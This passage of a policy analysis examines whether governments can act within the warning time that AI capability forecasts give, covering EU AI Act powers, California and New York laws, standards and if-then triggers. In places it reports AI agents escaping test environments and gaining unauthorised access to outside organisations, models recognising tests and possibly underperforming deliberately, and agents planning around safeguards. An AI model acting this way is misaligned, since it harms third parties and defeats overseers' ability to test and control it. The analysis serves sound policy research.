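| First EU technical standard | May 2023 (request) | October 2026 (publication) | – | – | 41 (request to publication) | No |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 12 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 22 | No |
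| Illinois SB 315, first duties | – | July 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 5 to 6 from signature | Only if already signed |
| Illinois SB 315, audits | – | July 2026 | January 2027 | 2028 | at least 17 from signature | No |
| US SAFE AI Act (draft) | – | – | – | 18 months after enactment | more than 18 | No |

Of the measures with a full timeline, only the postponement took less than ten months, and it mostly changed dates. Among the laws that created new duties, SB 53 came closest to that. A hundredfold forecast gives 14 to 20 months when efficiency gains are counted, which would have been enough time for SB 53 but not for the RAISE Act.

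California and New York each took about nine months to get from a bill to a signature. They differed mostly in the wait before the law took effect, which was three months in California and a year in New York. Legislators choose the length of that wait, so it is the easiest part of the process to shorten. But companies need some of it to prepare, especially if a law requires something they have never done before.

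### Technical standards

Laws often leave the details to technical standards. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirement. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a revised one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the European Parliament timeline lists the rest as still in development. The missing standards were one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

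Standards are further off for general-purpose models, which are the ones compute forecasts are about. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any. If it did so that month and the first standard took as long as the one on quality management, it would appear in May 2030. For now, the Commission points developers to a code of practice, which doesn't carry the same legal presumption as a standard.

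California and New York avoided this delay by having developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, which is much faster than agreeing on a common standard. The drawback is that each company largely decides what its framework contains, so regulators can enforce its promises but have little control over how demanding they are.

### Powers that already exist

Governments can act much sooner when the law is already in place. *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the threshold for "systemic risk", or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP meets this threshold.

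The words "will meet it" make this notice a kind of advance warning. According to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, developers allocate compute well before a large run, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. In the earlier example, a four-month run starts on 1 March and the developer releases the model on 1 October. If the developer knows the size of the run when it starts, the notice is due by 15 March, three and a half months before training ends and six and a half before release.

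A notice of this kind reports the size of a model but not what it will be able to do. A capability forecast estimates how much compute an ability will take. A regulator who has both can check whether a run already under way is likely to produce the ability, provided the developer also discloses how efficient its methods are. Without that disclosure, the regulator is comparing raw compute with a forecast in effective compute.

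The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and first used them about three weeks later, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use. If a developer doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine. Fines for breaking the AI Act's rules can reach 3% of a company's annual turnover.

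The European Commission's *Article 93* also allows stronger measures. The Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The article sets no minimum waiting period, but the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Outsiders took between a few weeks and two and a half months to publish their tests of GLM-5.3. An evaluation of that length fits within a fourfold warning if it starts promptly.

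These powers may not cover testing before release, when danger first appears. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report that the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, which would exclude testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. If the lawyers are right, the EU's fast powers cover the period after release much better than the months of testing and internal use before it.

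### Why an incident report is not a forecast

State laws also set deadlines for reporting incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers must tell New York about critical safety incidents within 72 hours and California within 15 days. Both deadlines are much shorter than the time it takes to pass a law, but they are not a substitute for faster legislation.

A forecast gives people time before an event, whereas the deadline for an incident report is counted from when something has already gone wrong and the developer has noticed. If an AI agent has entered a hospital's systems, it can matter a great deal to the hospital whether the report is due within 72 hours or 15 days, but either report would come too late to prevent that first intrusion.

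An incident report does give regulators warning of similar models to come. Suppose the model in the example causes a serious incident on its release date, 1 October, and its developer notices at once. New York would receive a report by 4 October and California by 16 October. If open-weight developers match the model after three months, either state would have about eleven to thirteen weeks before anyone can download a similar one. With the longer lag in cybersecurity, they would have five and a half to seven months. For this purpose, a report is better evidence than a forecast because the incident has already shown that the ability exists.

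### What fits and what doesn't

With four to ten months of warning, a government that already has the legal powers can test models, demand information from developers, issue notices and order emergency restrictions. It can also hire specialists, if its budget and recruitment rules allow. With four months, it would have time for only one thorough round of testing before it had to decide.

A new institution is unlikely to be ready, even when a law already provides for it. The AI Act creates a scientific panel to advise on enforcement and warn of dangers. The EU appointed the panel's members in June 2026, 22 months after the Act entered into force, and they first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

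International bodies take a similar time to set up, even when they have no power over anyone. The UN General Assembly established a panel of 40 independent experts on AI in August 2025. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face breach, about 13 months later. Most of that time went on setting up the panel. The breach happened only in summer 2026, so a panel that already exists can respond within a few months.

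Treaties take even longer. Negotiations on the Council of Europe's convention on AI began in 2022, and it opened for signature more than two years later, in September 2024. Countries then had to ratify it. The countries that matter most may never agree. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes an initiative to create a body that would monitor AI safety across borders, led by Finland and Norway and signed by 20 more countries. The EU supports it, but the United States opposes international regulation of this kind.

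### Writing the rules in advance

Most of the time in the table went on work that lawmakers could do before any forecast arrives, such as negotiating, drafting and consulting. They could pass a law now that takes effect only when specified evidence appears. Open Philanthropy points out that such if-then commitments suit people who disagree about how fast AI will progress. A sceptic can accept a strict rule on models that design weapons because they expect it never to apply.

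Writing rules in advance could make a regulator much more likely to respond in time. Suppose a regulator needs eighteen months to respond but can do fifteen months of the work in advance. By the earlier estimates, an eighteen-month response to a fourfold forecast has at best about a 1% chance of being in time, while a three-month response has a 70 to 84% chance. Those estimates assume that the regulator sees the forecast on the day the reference model is finished. If testing and publication take two months, the three-month response's chance falls to between 39 and 64%.

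The AI Act already contains a trigger based on evidence. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU or should count as a systemic-risk model. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission can then investigate, and it may classify a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold. This addresses one weakness of compute thresholds, which is that better algorithms allow developers to train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold. How well it would work depends on three assumptions that also apply to any other rule of this type.

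**Someone must be able to measure the trigger.** Developers can measure compute fairly easily, but it is a poor guide to danger. A sound test of the dangerous ability itself is a better guide. Open Philanthropy argued in 2025 that evaluations were not mature enough for their role in if-then commitments. Many tests could show that a model was too weak to be dangerous, but a high score was not strong evidence that it could cause serious harm. For example, the hacking test Cybench measures skills that lead up to a catastrophic attack, but not the ability to discover the most valuable unknown software flaws. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous model could score below the trigger.

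The wording of the trigger can make up for some of this. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A rule could likewise apply unless the developer shows that the model lacks this ability. Such a rule would demand less of the tests because it relies on what they do best. It would also produce more false alarms, and it would still fail if a model deliberately did badly on the tests.

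**Regulators also need time to prepare their response.** The EU had the legal basis for qualified alerts long before it had a panel to send them. In November 2026 the AI Office was still asking experts how to carry out "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Uuk also notes criticism of the pace and resources of the EU's enforcement.

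Developers have to carry out part of the response. A trigger can require a company to protect its model weights against theft immediately, but Anthropic took 20 months to put its own stronger protections in place. Rules meant to take effect at short notice should require measures a developer can take at once, such as postponing a release or limiting access. Slower measures, including security, have to be mandatory before the trigger.

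**Officials have to act on a forecast that may be wrong.** The AI Act offers little guidance on this. Developers must report a model that will cross the compute threshold, but a qualified alert about danger concerns a model that "poses" a concrete risk, which is a poor fit for a prediction about a model nobody has trained yet. The Commission "may" act on an alert and "may" request measures, so it could also wait for something more certain.

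There is little evidence about how officials would behave. Euractiv notes that the Commission's first requests came a few weeks after a series of security incidents at AI laboratories. The Commission's powers had only just begun, so it could not have acted earlier, and the timing may not mean that it responds more readily to events than to predictions. A legislature worried about hesitation could make the response automatic unless an official publishes reasons for stopping it, but a faulty test could then trigger restrictions that nobody wanted.

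### The case for waiting

The history of the AI Act gives some support for legislating later. The Commission's 2021 draft had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the slow negotiations gave lawmakers time to notice the omission. If the EU had adopted that draft within a year, the law would have lacked rules for the technology that now worries regulators most.

The rules for high-risk systems show what can happen when lawmakers set duties before anyone knows how to meet them. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money early, while those that did nothing gained 16 months. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time. If so, rules set too early can be hard to correct even when lawmakers reopen them. But Raposo is criticizing heavy duties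 on a wide range of products, and the argument applies less to a narrow rule that takes effect only when a model passes a test for dangerous capabilities.

False alarms also do harm beyond the wasted preparation. If the Commission classifies a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. A mistaken decision could therefore last as long as the entire warning period that a fourfold forecast gives. Each false alarm also gives companies and ministers a reason to ignore the next warning.

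Waiting can also improve the forecast. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, an ability forecast to appear at four times today's level will be only about one doubling away after three months. In experiments by Snell and colleagues, the shortest-range forecast was much more accurate than the longest-range one, though the two concerned different tasks. A regulator whose response takes one month would do well to wait three months for the better forecast, since about three more would remain, but one whose response takes five months would finish too late if it waited that long.

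The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for the details of rules, which quickly go out of date. It is much weaker for general powers, trained staff and access to developers' data, which take a long time to obtain and remain useful even if the first forecast is wrong.

### Preparing society for a capability that spreads

The rules described so far all apply to developers, and they become much less effective once anyone can download a model with the ability. Recital 112 acknowledges that necessary measures may be harder to carry out after an open-source release. Governments can also prepare the people and systems that the ability would be used against. In cybersecurity, this could mean getting software fixes to users faster, since GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. It could also mean giving defenders early access to strong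 models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

There is more time for this work before open-weight models catch up, ten months in the earlier example or 13 to 14 months in cybersecurity. It also depends less on an accurate forecast. Faster software fixes protect against human hackers too, so they help even if the predicted ability arrives a year late, and they work regardless of which company or country develops it first.

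Other industries offer methods to copy. The UN's expert panel points to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. It also warns that these methods may not be enough for AI agents that are hard to monitor, and that today's safeguards may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them.

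Some defences would take longer than any of these warnings allows, or cannot begin until the specific threat is known. In 2020 researchers took about eleven months to get from the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus to the first authorised vaccine that had completed large trials. Given only a forecast that models will soon help people design pathogens, researchers could not start on a vaccine until an outbreak showed which pathogen to target. Governments could still use the ten months to screen orders for synthetic DNA more thoroughly, stockpile protective equipment and reserve factory capacity.
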